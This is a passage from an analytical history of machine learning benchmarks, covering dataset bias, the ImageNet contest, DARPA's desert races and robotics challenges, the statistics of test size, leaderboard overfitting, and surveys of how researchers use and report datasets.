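The single rows are hard to interpret because some datasets are much easier than others. When Torralba and Efros repeated the test with people instead of cars, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7% on ImageNet and 33.9% on the other datasets, because Caltech 101 and MSRC were very easy. The averages in the bottom row avoid this problem because every dataset serves as the test equally often in both columns. For people, the classifiers averaged 43.7% on the dataset they were trained on and 23.4% on the others, a loss about as large as the one for cars.

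Torralba and Efros also measured how useful training pictures from one dataset were for a test on another. On the PASCAL test, one LabelMe picture of a car was as useful as about 0.26 of a PASCAL picture, and they estimated that a modest improvement would take 50,000 LabelMe pictures. They judged the existing datasets "better than nothing, but not by much" for training systems to work in the real world.

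*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011) acknowledged that the methods of the time may deserve some of the blame for poor results on new datasets, since people also learn to see in limited surroundings and cope well elsewhere. But it pointed out that no reasonable program could learn from rear views of racing cars that the side view of a family saloon is also a car. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) returned to the question after ten years of work on larger and more varied datasets. It notes that neural networks had meanwhile become far better at discovering patterns in data, including bias. Better methods alone therefore don't remove the problem.

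### ImageNet and the 2012 result

Li, by then at Princeton, thought vision research needed far more data. In 2007 she set out to collect pictures for some 22,000 categories, and a mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". She and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to label the pictures. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, cut this to two years. The conference where she presented the dataset in 2009 gave it only a poster, so she started a contest to get people to use her data, whereas in speech research a funder had demanded the tests.

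Eleven teams entered the ImageNet competition in 2010. Fewer entered in 2011, and the winning top-5 error fell only from 28.2% to 25.8%. Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was too hard for the available methods. Then in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional neural network, which searches for the same small patterns all over an image. Their program, now called AlexNet, had an error of 16.4%. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo using older methods, had an error of 26.2%.

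Russakovsky and colleagues checked how much of such a gap luck in the choice of test pictures could explain. They drew 100,000 pictures at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculated each program's error. They did this at least 20,000 times. In 99.9% of the draws, AlexNet's error lay between 16.04% and 16.80% and the runner-up's between 25.71% and 26.65%, so this contest had a clear winner, unlike the 2010 PASCAL contest.

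When Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence, LeCun stood up and called it a turning point. "This is proof," he said. Within months Google had paid $44 million for the company that Hinton and the two students formed. Other vision researchers were convinced too. The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, more than the previous three contests combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. In 2014 almost all of the 36 teams did, and the winning error was 6.7%.

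AlexNet's result in the ImageNet contest was good evidence for combining an old idea with new data and hardware, but it could not show how much each contributed. Understanding AI points out that AlexNet's design differed little from LeCun's networks of the 1990s. AlexNet was much larger, with 60 million adjustable values against 60,000 in a network LeCun described in 1998. The Toronto team trained it on pictures from ImageNet, using graphics chips, which LeCun did not have. The review *Academic competitions* (2023) seems about right in calling the contest a catalyst and test bed for these methods but not their source.

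Because the contest provided a shared training set, researchers could sometimes separate the effect of better methods from that of more data. The best score for detecting objects rose from 22.6% in 2013 to 43.9% in 2014, but the organisers had also added training data. The University of Amsterdam's 2013 method scored 22.6% on the old data and 26.3% on the new. Its 2014 method scored 32.0% on the same new data. For this team, more data therefore added about four percentage points and the better method about six.

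According to *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a trained human has an error of about 5% on the ImageNet task, and people sometimes call ResNet, which won the 2015 contest with 3.57%, "super-human". The human figure matches one person's result. Russakovsky and colleagues had two people label test pictures. One practised on 500 pictures, labelled 1,500 and got 5.1% wrong. The other practised on only 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong, and nearly half of those errors came from overlooking the right category in the list of 1,000. The better annotator's most common mistake was to confuse similar animals, in a test with more than 120 kinds of dog. The program that won in 2014 was good at identifying dogs but had trouble with small objects and colour-filtered photographs. ResNet's score therefore showed that it was better than one well-practised person at this labelling task, but not that it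 had better sight.

After the classification contest ended, it was left to later experiments, with newly collected photographs, to test how well the gains held up.

### Two races across the desert

In 2003 DARPA decided to use a cash prize to speed up robotics research on self-driving vehicles. Congress had given it the power to award such prizes and had set a goal that a third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015.

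In the first Grand Challenge, on 13 March 2004, vehicles had to cover 142 miles of desert from near Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada, within ten hours and without human control. Under its *Rules*, DARPA offered $1 million to the fastest team, with no other prizes and no promise of a government contract. In the speech contests, by contrast, doing well could bring a research grant.

DARPA had expected perhaps half a dozen teams, but 106 applied. Fifteen vehicles started and none finished. One crashed into a fence, and another went into reverse after encountering sagebrush. The best, from Carnegie Mellon, got about seven miles before it took a hairpin turn too fast. DARPA announced a second race the next day and later doubled the prize. A decade later, DARPA (2014) said the first race had still been worthwhile because it created a community of innovators.

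For the 2005 race, DARPA used something closer to a series of tests. Its staff reviewed videos from 136 of the 195 teams that applied, then visited 118 teams and watched each vehicle run a standard course of about 200 metres three times. They invited 43 teams to a speedway, where the course included a tunnel that blocked satellite signals, and let 23 start the race. DARPA had closed the area around the route ten weeks earlier, and teams learned the exact route two hours before they started. This secrecy served the same purpose as ImageNet's hidden labels, because teams could not tune their vehicles to a road they had not seen.

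Five vehicles completed the 132-mile course. Stanford's Stanley, a Volkswagen with sensors on its roof, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of the second vehicle. The fifth, a large truck named TerraMax, stopped overnight in the desert and finished the next day.

In its report to Congress, DARPA (2006) concluded that every vehicle had been mechanically capable of finishing and that the race had mostly tested software. The Stanford team had expected software to matter most, so it used a standard car, began testing a complete system in December 2004, and kept its testers separate from its programmers.

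DARPA also told Congress that the finishers had shown "conclusively" that such vehicles could cross rough ground at militarily useful speeds and distances. That claim is reasonable, because one success is enough to show that something is possible. The race is much weaker evidence of reliability, because each vehicle drove the route once and 18 of the 23 did not finish. It is also uncertain whether the order of the leading vehicles reflected their quality, since 11 minutes separated the first two after nearly seven hours. But DARPA found that vehicles that did well at the speedway also tended to do well in the desert, so the overall ranking was probably not luck.

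### Rescue robots and warehouse shelves

The DARPA Robotics Challenge was a contest for robots that could help after a disaster. DARPA chose tasks relevant to that work and designed the contest to be extremely difficult. In the June 2015 finals, each robot had an hour to drive a vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, deal with rubble and climb stairs. Human operators could help from a distance, but DARPA deliberately degraded the connection, as a real disaster might.

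The rules had been easier at the 2013 trials, when cables powered the robots and the operators had a constant connection. Three of the 16 teams won more than half the available points at the trials, and ten of 23 did so at the finals, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*. The two sets of scores are not on the same scale, but the harder conditions should have lowered scores at the finals, so the teams had very likely improved.

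A South Korean team won the $2 million first prize. Scientific American's *Korean Robot Takes Home $2M Prize in DARPA Challenge* reported that the team's robot, which could kneel and roll on wheels, finished all eight tasks in under 45 minutes. MIT Technology Review's *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA’s Challenge* described other robots grasping at thin air, walking into walls or falling over.

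ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports the conclusions of one group of entrants, who remarked that even drunk people know to hold on to something. Their robot did not, because they had avoided contact with nearby supports. Such contact makes a task mechanically easier but complicates the algorithms. They also thought the most cost-effective way to improve performance was to work on how operators and robots interact. The scores reflected the combined performance of the robots and the people operating them.

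The first Amazon Picking Challenge, held in Seattle in 2015, set a narrower task. A robot working alone had 20 minutes to take 12 named products from a warehouse shelf and put them in a container. Teams knew the 25 possible products in advance, including a rubber duck, a spark plug and a packet of biscuits. Each team drew one of five shelf arrangements, which the organisers had designed to be equally difficult. Correll, Bekris and colleagues (2016), who included contest organisers and team leaders, describe the results and a survey of the 26 teams in *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge*.

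A correct item earned 10 to 20 points, depending on how crowded its bin was, with up to three more for a difficult object. A team lost 12 points for taking out a wrong item and not putting it back. These weights had a large effect on the ranking. Team K picked four correct items, the third-highest number, but came eighth with 15 points because it also picked three wrong items and dropped an item. Another team came fifth with one correct item, worth 23 points, though a warehouse manager might well have ranked the two teams differently.

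The winners, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten correct items and scored 148 of a possible 190 points. Half of the 26 teams scored nothing. Correll and colleagues attributed much of this to system integration, which meant getting dozens of components to work together. One promising team was given an arrangement with a bottle of glue in a low corner bin, and its robot wound the vacuum hose around its own arm. The team from Duke University taped an umbrella to its robot to block the lights in the hall. Groups with a strong record in computer vision did not do especially well. The Berlin robot used suction and did not use motion planning, a standard method for computing a collision-free path in advance.

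The contest also gave a rough measure of the robots' absolute performance, which would matter more to Amazon than which team won. The best robot handled about 30 items an hour with a 16% failure rate, while a person doing a harder version of the job handles about 400 an hour with very few errors.

Correll and colleagues ask whether robotics should consider lessons about integration as worthy of publication as technical advances. They also report complaints that a rich company was steering publicly funded laboratories towards its own problems while investing little. Despite the complaints, Amazon continued the contest, choosing 16 teams for the 2016 finals and adding a task in which robots put products on the shelf. A Dutch team won both events, as its members describe in *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016).

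### Why DARPA tested speech and vehicles differently

DARPA tested speech recognition programs by their error rate on recordings, but it tested autonomous vehicles by having them drive through a desert. This is partly because a program's output doesn't change the recording, whereas a vehicle's steering changes what its cameras record next. Stored images can test whether a program recognises a rock, but not whether the vehicle recovers after swerving to avoid it. The same difference appeared after the first Amazon contest. Researchers at Rutgers University published thousands of images of the contest's products, with their exact positions, which could be used to test whether software recognised a book on a shelf but not whether a robot could take the book off it.

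But subject matter doesn't explain why DARPA held a public race. Its staff had already run 118 teams' vehicles over a standard course, with no crowd or television cameras. They could have repeated that test every year and awarded grants based on the results, much as the agency had done for speech.

Such tests were rare because they were expensive. The 2005 race cost DARPA about $7.8 million on top of the prize, and it needed more than 200 staff in the last two weeks, including crews to follow every vehicle with an emergency stop switch. A speech researcher, by contrast, could rescore a program every hour for almost nothing. Cost can't be why DARPA preferred a race to a dataset, since the race was surely more expensive. But the race may still have been a cheap way to get vehicles built, because the rules barred teams from charging their expenses to government contracts, and the semi-finalists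 alone brought in more than 1,000 people.

The funder's aim better explains the publicity. Sears had wanted to measure what DARPA's money had already bought. With the vehicles, the agency wanted to attract people who had never worked with the Defense Department and to change minds in the military about what was possible. A table of error rates would have done little to achieve that. In its report to Congress, DARPA called media coverage "an essential part of program impact", and it displayed the five finishers in the courtyard of the Pentagon. The report is not neutral evidence, because DARPA was justifying its use of the prize money. DARPA also listed the direct comparison of competing technologies among the benefits, so measurement was still one of the aims, though no longer the main one.

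DARPA published a standardised ranking of 23 vehicles in the 2005 race by distance and speed, all on the same secret route and under the same rules. The race differed from a benchmark mainly in that each vehicle had one trial and the test closed after two days, so a team with a new vehicle in 2006 could not race Stanley over the same ground under the same conditions. ImageNet was much closer to the speech contests and to later language benchmarks, with stored examples, automatic marking and a score that anyone could try to beat. Its classification test stayed the same from 2012, so a team in 2014 could measure its program directly against AlexNet.

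## Theory: the costs and incentives that favour shared tests

The historical record suggests several reasons for the reliance on benchmarks, but they usually operated together, so we can't tell from the record alone which mattered most. But the reasons lead to different predictions about robotics. If shared tests spread because they are cheap, we would expect roboticists to adopt them as soon as robot tests become cheap. If they spread because language models have no single use, we would expect roboticists to adopt them when robots become general-purpose.

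### Cheap to run and free to copy

Any test score is partly luck. Suppose a system's true success rate is $p$ and the test has $n$ independent questions or trials. About 95% of the time, the score will fall within this margin of $p$:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems counts 14,042 questions in MMLU, slightly fewer than the original paper reported. If a model gets half of them right, the margin of error on its score is 0.8 percentage points. For a robot that succeeds in 10 of 20 trials, the margin is 22 points, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

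Comparing two systems takes more data, because both scores contain error. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, calculate that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy. They accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is. The standard formula gives their figure:

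$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates and $\bar{p}$ is their average. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. With 20 trials per policy, a team has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it is more than 40 percentage points wide.

How long 356 trials take depends on the task. Sandhu, Sick and colleagues (2026) report in *ScaleEvals* that one robot station, with people resetting the scene, completes 14.8 trials an hour. At that rate, each policy needs 24 hours on the robot and about 14 hours of someone's attention. *RoboDojo* (2026) describes a standardised test rig that completed 180 trials in 202 minutes. At that speed, 356 trials would take just under seven hours. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of simple tasks on a cheap arm, allowed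 30 seconds for each attempt and 20 for the reset, so 356 trials would take at most five hours. These figures are for a single comparison at one level of difficulty. A full evaluation of a general-purpose policy on many tasks can easily take several days, according to Zhou, Atreya and colleagues in *AutoEval* (2025).

Closely matched policies are harder to tell apart. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), compared policies on putting a carrot on a plate, and the leading policy sometimes changed as they ran more trials. They estimated that 200 trials per policy would give only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference, and that an 80% chance would take 500.

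The formula treats questions and trials alike, so a language model also has to answer 356 questions to show that ten-point gap. But a program can ask the questions unattended, and nothing has to be reset between them. The full MMLU is large enough to detect a gap of about 1.7 points between two models that score near 50%.

Most robot papers use far fewer trials than they need for statistically reliable results. The review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends about 100 for a single success rate, and quotes a warning from a Toyota Research Institute team that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". As a partial remedy, it describes scoring how far the robot got, instead of only whether it finished, which can cut the number of trials needed from 80 to 18.

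Language tests are less precise than the simple margin suggests. Questions often come in clusters, such as several about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may miss all of them. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for clusters can more than triple the standard error. Tripling MMLU's margin would make it about 2.5 points, still a ninth of the robot's. But language researchers don't always use this advantage in precision. Newer tests tend to be smaller, because experts write the questions. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) has 899 questions and warns that it can't reliably separate models less than about two points apart. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for checking statistical significance, re-analysed one public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant.

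Sharing a test saves laboratories the work of writing their own questions and makes their results comparable. Low running costs alone don't explain why researchers share tests, because a laboratory's own questions would be just as cheap to run. A file of questions can be shared for almost nothing, but a robot test is much harder to copy. The RoboDojo rig fixes the positions of the arms, cameras and lights, and its screen lays a picture of the correct starting arrangement over the live video so that a tester can put every object back in place. Teams elsewhere can connect their policies to it over the internet. This is a reasonable solution, but each laboratory has to build the rig or wait for a turn on someone else's.

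Roboticists' experience with simulators is good evidence that cost matters, as predicted. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) say in *RoboLab* that real-world evaluation is "prohibitively expensive" and that this led roboticists to simulated benchmarks. Once roboticists had tests that were cheap and easy to copy, they used them much as language researchers use theirs, and had the same trouble with saturation. But cost explains little about how language research differs from vision, because photographs are as cheap to copy as exam questions. It also doesn't explain why, as Hardt notes, technology executives recite MMLU scores to shareholders.

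### Why reuse did not ruin the test

People tend to run a test constantly when it costs nothing to run, and according to textbooks this should make the test less reliable. A held-out test set is meant to catch overfitting, where a program fits accidental features of its training examples and does worse on new ones. A program that had memorised its training data would get a perfect score on that data and fail the held-out test.

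The test set can cope with a surprising number of programs, provided nobody uses earlier scores to design later ones. If researchers fix $k$ programs in advance and score them all on $n$ examples, the probability that any score is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

For a test of 10,000 examples, the formula guarantees with 95% confidence that a single program's score is within 1.4 points of its true value. For a million programs, it guarantees at the same confidence that every score is within 3 points. The margin grows slowly with the number of programs because $k$ enters the formula only through its logarithm.

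The guarantee fails when researchers learn from their scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack on the kind of leaderboard run by Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction contests. Suppose each hidden answer is 0 or 1. The attacker submits lists of random guesses, keeps those that score 50% or better, and then submits the majority vote of the lists it kept. On average, those lists agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and voting amplifies this small advantage. On a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers, a thousand random lists would produce a final score of roughly 61%. The same entry would score 50% on fresh examples, because the attacker has learned nothing about the subject.

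Their remedy, the Ladder, limits how much a participant can learn. It works as follows:

1. The organiser sets a step size, $\eta$, and records each participant's best error rate so far.
2. When a new entry arrives, the program calculates its error rate on the hidden answers.
3. If the entry beats the previous best by more than $\eta$, the program publishes the new error rate, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$.
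4. Otherwise it shows the old best again, so the participant learns only that the entry was not a clear improvement.

An error rate can't fall below zero, so there can be only about $1/\eta$ published improvements, however many entries someone submits. This limits the number of different histories of feedback that a participant could see. Blum and Hardt count those histories and apply the earlier formula to all of them at once. They prove that, with a suitable $\eta$, the published figure is very likely to stay close to the true error rate of the best entry so far. The worst error grows no faster than

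$$\left(\frac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

while an attacker can push the error of an ordinary leaderboard up in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. Going from 100 entries to 10,000 makes the ordinary figure ten times larger and the Ladder's only about a quarter larger.

The guarantee covers only the best entry, and it weakens if one participant holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data needed then grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

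Real contestants rarely behave like the attacker. Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to rescore the 1,785 valid entries from 200 teams in a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's own. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) found little sign of substantial overfitting in more than 100 Kaggle contests. As a possible explanation, Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who use the test set only to check whether a new program clearly beats their last one are, in effect, running the Ladder themselves.

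Hardt argues more broadly that benchmarks produce reliable rankings even where their scores are unreliable. If a new set of photographs is harder, every program's score may fall, but a better program will usually still score higher than a worse one. That order is what matters to a researcher choosing between methods. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's group describes ImageNot, a dataset made to differ from ImageNet in everything but its size and number of categories. When the group trained well-known vision programs on ImageNot from scratch, the programs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

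There are hints of the same pattern in two other studies. In *K-Bench* (2026), three AI judges put the runs of nine models in nearly the same order, but two of the models reached a score of 8 according to two judges and none did according to the third. Sandhu and colleagues ranked five robot policies by average progress on their tasks, once with an automated system and once by hand. Only the bottom two changed places, although the best policy succeeded in 13% of the automated trials and 32% of the manual ones. Five policies are too few to establish much, and agreement between judges doesn't show that a ranking would hold on different tasks.

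Hardt's argument also depends on the models being trained on the same data. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) accepts the argument under that condition, but calls specific accuracy numbers essentially meaningless. Language models have no common training set, so "a worse model may have simply crammed better for the test," as Hardt puts it. One remedy is to give every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. Hardt adds that combining many tasks into one ranking makes the order less stable.

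So the statistics do more to explain why benchmarks survived heavy use than why researchers adopted them. Hardt says as much when he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", since researchers put test sets on the internet when, according to the theory, they should have locked them away. The Ladder appeared almost 30 years after DARPA's first speech contest. The case for trusting rankings is also strongest for ImageNet-era vision and weaker for today's language models, so it can't explain why language research relies on benchmarks more.

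### A model with no single job

A bank can test a cheque reader on cheques, but a general chatbot might have to do tasks as different as writing a letter and debugging a program, so no single trial could show every buyer whether it is good enough. On this explanation, a broad score is used as a substitute for such a trial.

Hardt comes close to arguing this when explaining the move to tests that combine many tasks. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) describes an older parallel. By the 1960s, buyers of general-purpose computers had a growing number of expensive machines to choose from and wanted standard problems for comparing them. A consultancy, the Auerbach Corporation, published detailed reports of how different machines performed. The machines could be used for almost anything, and the benchmarks helped buyers justify the expense.

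The parallel is imperfect, because those tests usually timed jobs like the ones a buyer would run. A company choosing an accounting computer could tell fairly directly from a payroll benchmark how fast each machine would do its work. MMLU's questions about foreign policy and college chemistry are much further from what most people want a chatbot to do.

The more serious objection is that researchers also benchmarked systems with clear uses. Machine translation and document search both had shared scores long before general language models existed, and speech recognition is an even clearer example. Generality therefore isn't necessary for a culture of benchmarks and can't explain how that culture began.

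The generality of newer models may explain what changed around 2018. Even if BLEU was a poor measure of translation, a customer could judge a translated page by reading it. Netflix could ignore the winning entry in its own contest because it knew what its business needed. A general model's benchmark average has to serve people with no particular task in mind, such as investors and journalists. A company with a particular task can still test a model on its own work, so generality makes a broad score more convenient for announcements than necessary for buyers.

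Robotics also gives this explanation some support. Broad tests have appeared alongside robot policies that follow many different instructions. RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones, and averages the simulated results over five abilities, such as precision and memory. RoboLab has 120 tasks. But simulators became more capable over the same period, so the cost explanation predicts these benchmarks too.

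### When the score becomes the target

Competition gives people a reason to raise the score whether or not the system improves. This danger is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Campolo quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A developer judged by MMLU may train on questions like those in MMLU, just as a school judged by exam results may teach the exam.

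Economists have a standard way to analyse the problem. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) adapts a model of employers and workers in which the employer can reward only what it can measure. Here the benchmark designer chooses how much each test item counts, and developers put their effort where it pays. In the simplest case, where work on one item doesn't affect the others, the best weight for an item is

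$$v = \frac{m}{m + r\sigma^2}\,w$$

where $w$ is the item's value to society, $m$ is how readily effort improves it, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in its score, and $r$ is how much weight the model gives to risk. If $m$ and $r\sigma^2$ are equal, the item should count for half its social value. A designer who looked only at accuracy would miss the first part of this, because the right weight depends on how developers will respond as well as on what the item measures.

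A model by Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treats a benchmark as something that wears out. System $i$ has a true quality $q_i$ that nobody can observe, and the public sees only a score:

$$s_i = q_i + \xi_i + \frac{\epsilon_i}{B_t}$$

The term $\xi_i$ is a systematic error, such as a boost from contamination. The term $\epsilon_i$ is random noise, and $B_t$ is the benchmark's validity at time $t$. If validity halves, the random error doubles. Validity is a sum over the test's questions:

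$$B_t = \sum_j \omega_j\,\phi(\theta_j - c_t)\,(1 - z_j)$$

Question $j$ has weight $\omega_j$ and difficulty $\theta_j$, and $c_t$ is the capability of the best systems. The function $\phi$ is largest when $\theta_j = c_t$, since a question that every system gets right, or every system gets wrong, can't distinguish between them. The last factor accounts for exposure, where $z_j = 0$ for a fully secret question and $z_j = 1$ for one that developers have fully learned to exploit, which contributes nothing. A fixed test therefore loses validity as systems become too capable for its questions and as developers learn to exploit them.

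Someone then has to pay for new questions. The model assumes that the cost rises more and more steeply with difficulty, because few experts can write questions that challenge the best systems. It also assumes that whoever pays receives only a fraction $\alpha$ of the benefit, since regulators, buyers and rival laboratories can use a good benchmark for free. If $V$ is the benefit to society and $C$ is the cost of investing an amount $I$, the producer chooses $I$ to maximise $\alpha V - C$, while the best investment for society maximises $V - C$. For example, if $V = 2\sqrt{I}$ and $C = I^2/2$, the best investment for society is 1, but a producer who captures an eighth of the benefit will invest only 1/4.

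The result on underinvestment is sound, but it follows mostly from the assumption that $\alpha$ is below 1. This is the usual economics of public goods and is not specific to benchmarks. The equation for scores also models saturation oddly, because it implies that scores on a saturated test scatter more widely, whereas real scores cluster near the maximum. The equation makes more sense if $s_i$ is an estimate of quality inferred from the raw score.

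The assumption that costs rise steeply needs evidence the most. Esposito and Zhang use pay data from micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI work. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, they found that the pay premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This shows that hard work costs more, but not that the cost keeps accelerating as AI improves. Esposito is micro1's chief economist, and the company benefits if people believe that expert evaluators are scarce and valuable.

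There are reasons to doubt the assumption. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, benchmark builders discuss how AI can speed up their work. One of their tests consists of unsolved mathematics problems, so the people who choose the problems don't need to know the answers. Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 language benchmarks and found that tests written by experts lasted longer, as the model predicts. But keeping the test data hidden did not protect against saturation, which suggests that tests saturate more because language models become more capable than because the data is exposed.

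The arguments so far don't explain why anyone relies on benchmarks that competition keeps spoiling. Esposito and Zhang's account of incentives helps explain it. A company gains reputation and customers from a high score, so it has reason to publish scores, optimise for them and influence which questions a test includes. It can influence the questions without being dishonest, by leaving out a skill in which its model is weak. These incentives grow with the stakes. Once rivals publish their scores, a company that doesn't publish its own risks looking as if it has something to hide. Commercial competition can therefore keep benchmarks prominent even when experts distrust them. It can't be the original cause, because in 1987 the speech teams were competing for DARPA's approval.

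Robot tests are vulnerable to this pressure too. Trials are slow, so a team can't climb a leaderboard by submitting thousands of entries, but small samples make it easier to profit from luck. Suppose a team trains five equally good policies with a true success rate of 50%, gives each 20 trials and reports the best. That policy will on average look about 13 points better than it is, and the 100 trials take under seven hours at Sandhu and colleagues' manual rate. Doing the same with five equally good language models on MMLU would gain at most half a point on average. RoboDojo's organisers seem to expect such pressure, since they keep companies out of the official evaluation and check submitted policies on hidden arrangements of objects.

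### Scores as a way to end arguments

Campolo offers a social explanation, the "normalizing research" hypothesis, in which frequent scoring reduces conflict among researchers. AI has a long history of bitter disputes, including the one between researchers who wrote rules by hand and those who trained neural networks. Researchers who disagree about what intelligence is can still agree about which program made fewer errors, and then work on small improvements.

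The hypothesis draws on the historian Theodore Porter's work on the US Army Corps of Engineers, whose engineers adopted cost-benefit analysis when their judgment came under political attack. Speech researchers were in a similar position after Pierce's letter. Campolo explains why the researchers came to like being tested by quoting Liberman's remark that "iterated train-and-test cycles on this gambling game are addictive".

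A second hypothesis, "extrapolation", is that researchers define progress as beating the current state of the art and build a harder test when one saturates. They expect steady improvement without having to agree on where the field is going. If this is right, a saturated benchmark reduces confidence in that test but not in benchmarking, which may be why the practice has outlasted so many benchmarks.

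Campolo presents both ideas as hypotheses and doesn't test them. The 1988 speech contest fits the first, because a score settled a dispute that people had failed to settle by arguing. It also fits what Hardt calls the iron rule of machine learning, under which researchers compete on a fixed test. Freiesleben and Zezulka say that what began as a funder's tool had by then become a general expectation that a new method must beat the state of the art. But in 2017, when the field had many benchmarks, Rahimi and LeCun still disagreed about whether a better score was enough. Campolo acknowledges that scores can't settle which test a field should accept.

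If the hypothesis is right, we should also expect more argument in robotics, where people often dispute the score itself. A trial's score does little to settle a disagreement between laboratories when observers disagree about the trial, as they did with Kress-Gazit and colleagues' ice-pouring robot.

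## Studies of what researchers publish and say

Counts of papers published up to 2021 suggest that vision researchers relied on benchmarks at least as much as language researchers did. They reused well-known datasets at least as heavily and reported fewer statistical checks. Surveys and interviews help explain why researchers pursue high scores, but the samples are small, and none of them directly compares language research with vision or robotics.

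### Which datasets papers use

Before Bernard Koch wrote the history of benchmarking with Peterson, he, Denton and colleagues published a quantitative study of the subject, *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021). It uses records from Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to datasets and listed scores. Researchers at Facebook ran the site, and anyone could add a result. The main analysis covers 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as sentiment analysis and face recognition.

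For each task, the team measured how unevenly researchers used the available datasets. Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If a task has $n$ datasets, $x_i$ is the number of times papers used dataset $i$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average, then

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n(n-1)\,\bar{x}}$$

The coefficient is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. A task with four datasets, one used in 70 papers and the others in 10 each, has a coefficient of 0.60, which was also the median across tasks in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of tasks, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015.

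The study found no significant difference in concentration between language tasks and the rest. Concentration rose more slowly in language, while vision followed the general trend. However, the slower rise in language was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included all 269 of the site's broad tasks instead of only the larger half.

Language and vision differed more clearly in where their datasets came from. Borrowed datasets, meaning ones made for another task, accounted for 71.9% of use in the typical vision task and 27.4% in the typical language task. In a typical language task, 76.0% of the datasets were made for that task, compared with 53.3% in vision. Borrowing was extreme in image generation, where only about 7.5% of papers used a dataset designed for the purpose and many tested on collections like ImageNet, which Li's team built for recognising objects.

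Koch and colleagues suggest that text may be easier to collect and label, or that language tasks have larger communities, which can support their own datasets. None of them was a language researcher, and Koch said in a 2022 AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research*, that this made them hesitant to interpret the result. If text really is easier to collect, that had opposing effects, because it made existing tests easier to share but also made new ones easier to build.

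Many new tests go largely unused. In most tasks, researchers had created more datasets than they had borrowed from other tasks, but they used the new ones less. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected data on 1,688 vision and language benchmarks for *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. They too found that many never came into wide use, and that a large fraction quickly approached saturation.

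In the AIhub interview, Koch gave a social reason for this. A researcher may know of a dataset that suits the problem better but still choose a famous one so that others take the paper seriously. This is plausible, but counts of dataset use don't show why researchers chose a dataset. A famous dataset also has more earlier results to compare with, which is a good scientific reason to use it.

The counts are also limited by their source. Papers With Code included 58.9% of the papers from ten leading conferences, though these received 89.3% of the citations. None of the ten specialises in robotics. The site existed largely to track benchmark results, so papers without any were probably more likely to be missing. More importantly, concentration doesn't measure reliance, because researchers in a field could use a hundred benchmarks equally often and still judge every paper by its scores. So the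 study doesn't show that vision relied on benchmarks more than language did, but it doesn't support the idea that language was the exception either.

### How papers report their results

Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues at Google looked more closely at a smaller sample in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022). They read 200 papers from the conferences ACL (language), CVPR (vision) and MICCAI (medical imaging). All but five evaluated a machine learning model. The team recorded whether the test data came from the same source as the training data, as when researchers set aside some photographs from a collection for testing and train on the rest. They also recorded whether the paper reported statistical significance or any measure of uncertainty, such as error bars. A paper could count in several rows of the table.

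| | ACL (language) | CVPR (vision) | MICCAI (medical imaging) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that evaluated a model | 97 | 73 | 25 |
| Test data from the same source as the training data | 78 | 72 | 25 |
| Test data from a different source | 28 | 21 | 4 |
| Statistical significance | 24 | 0 | 7 |
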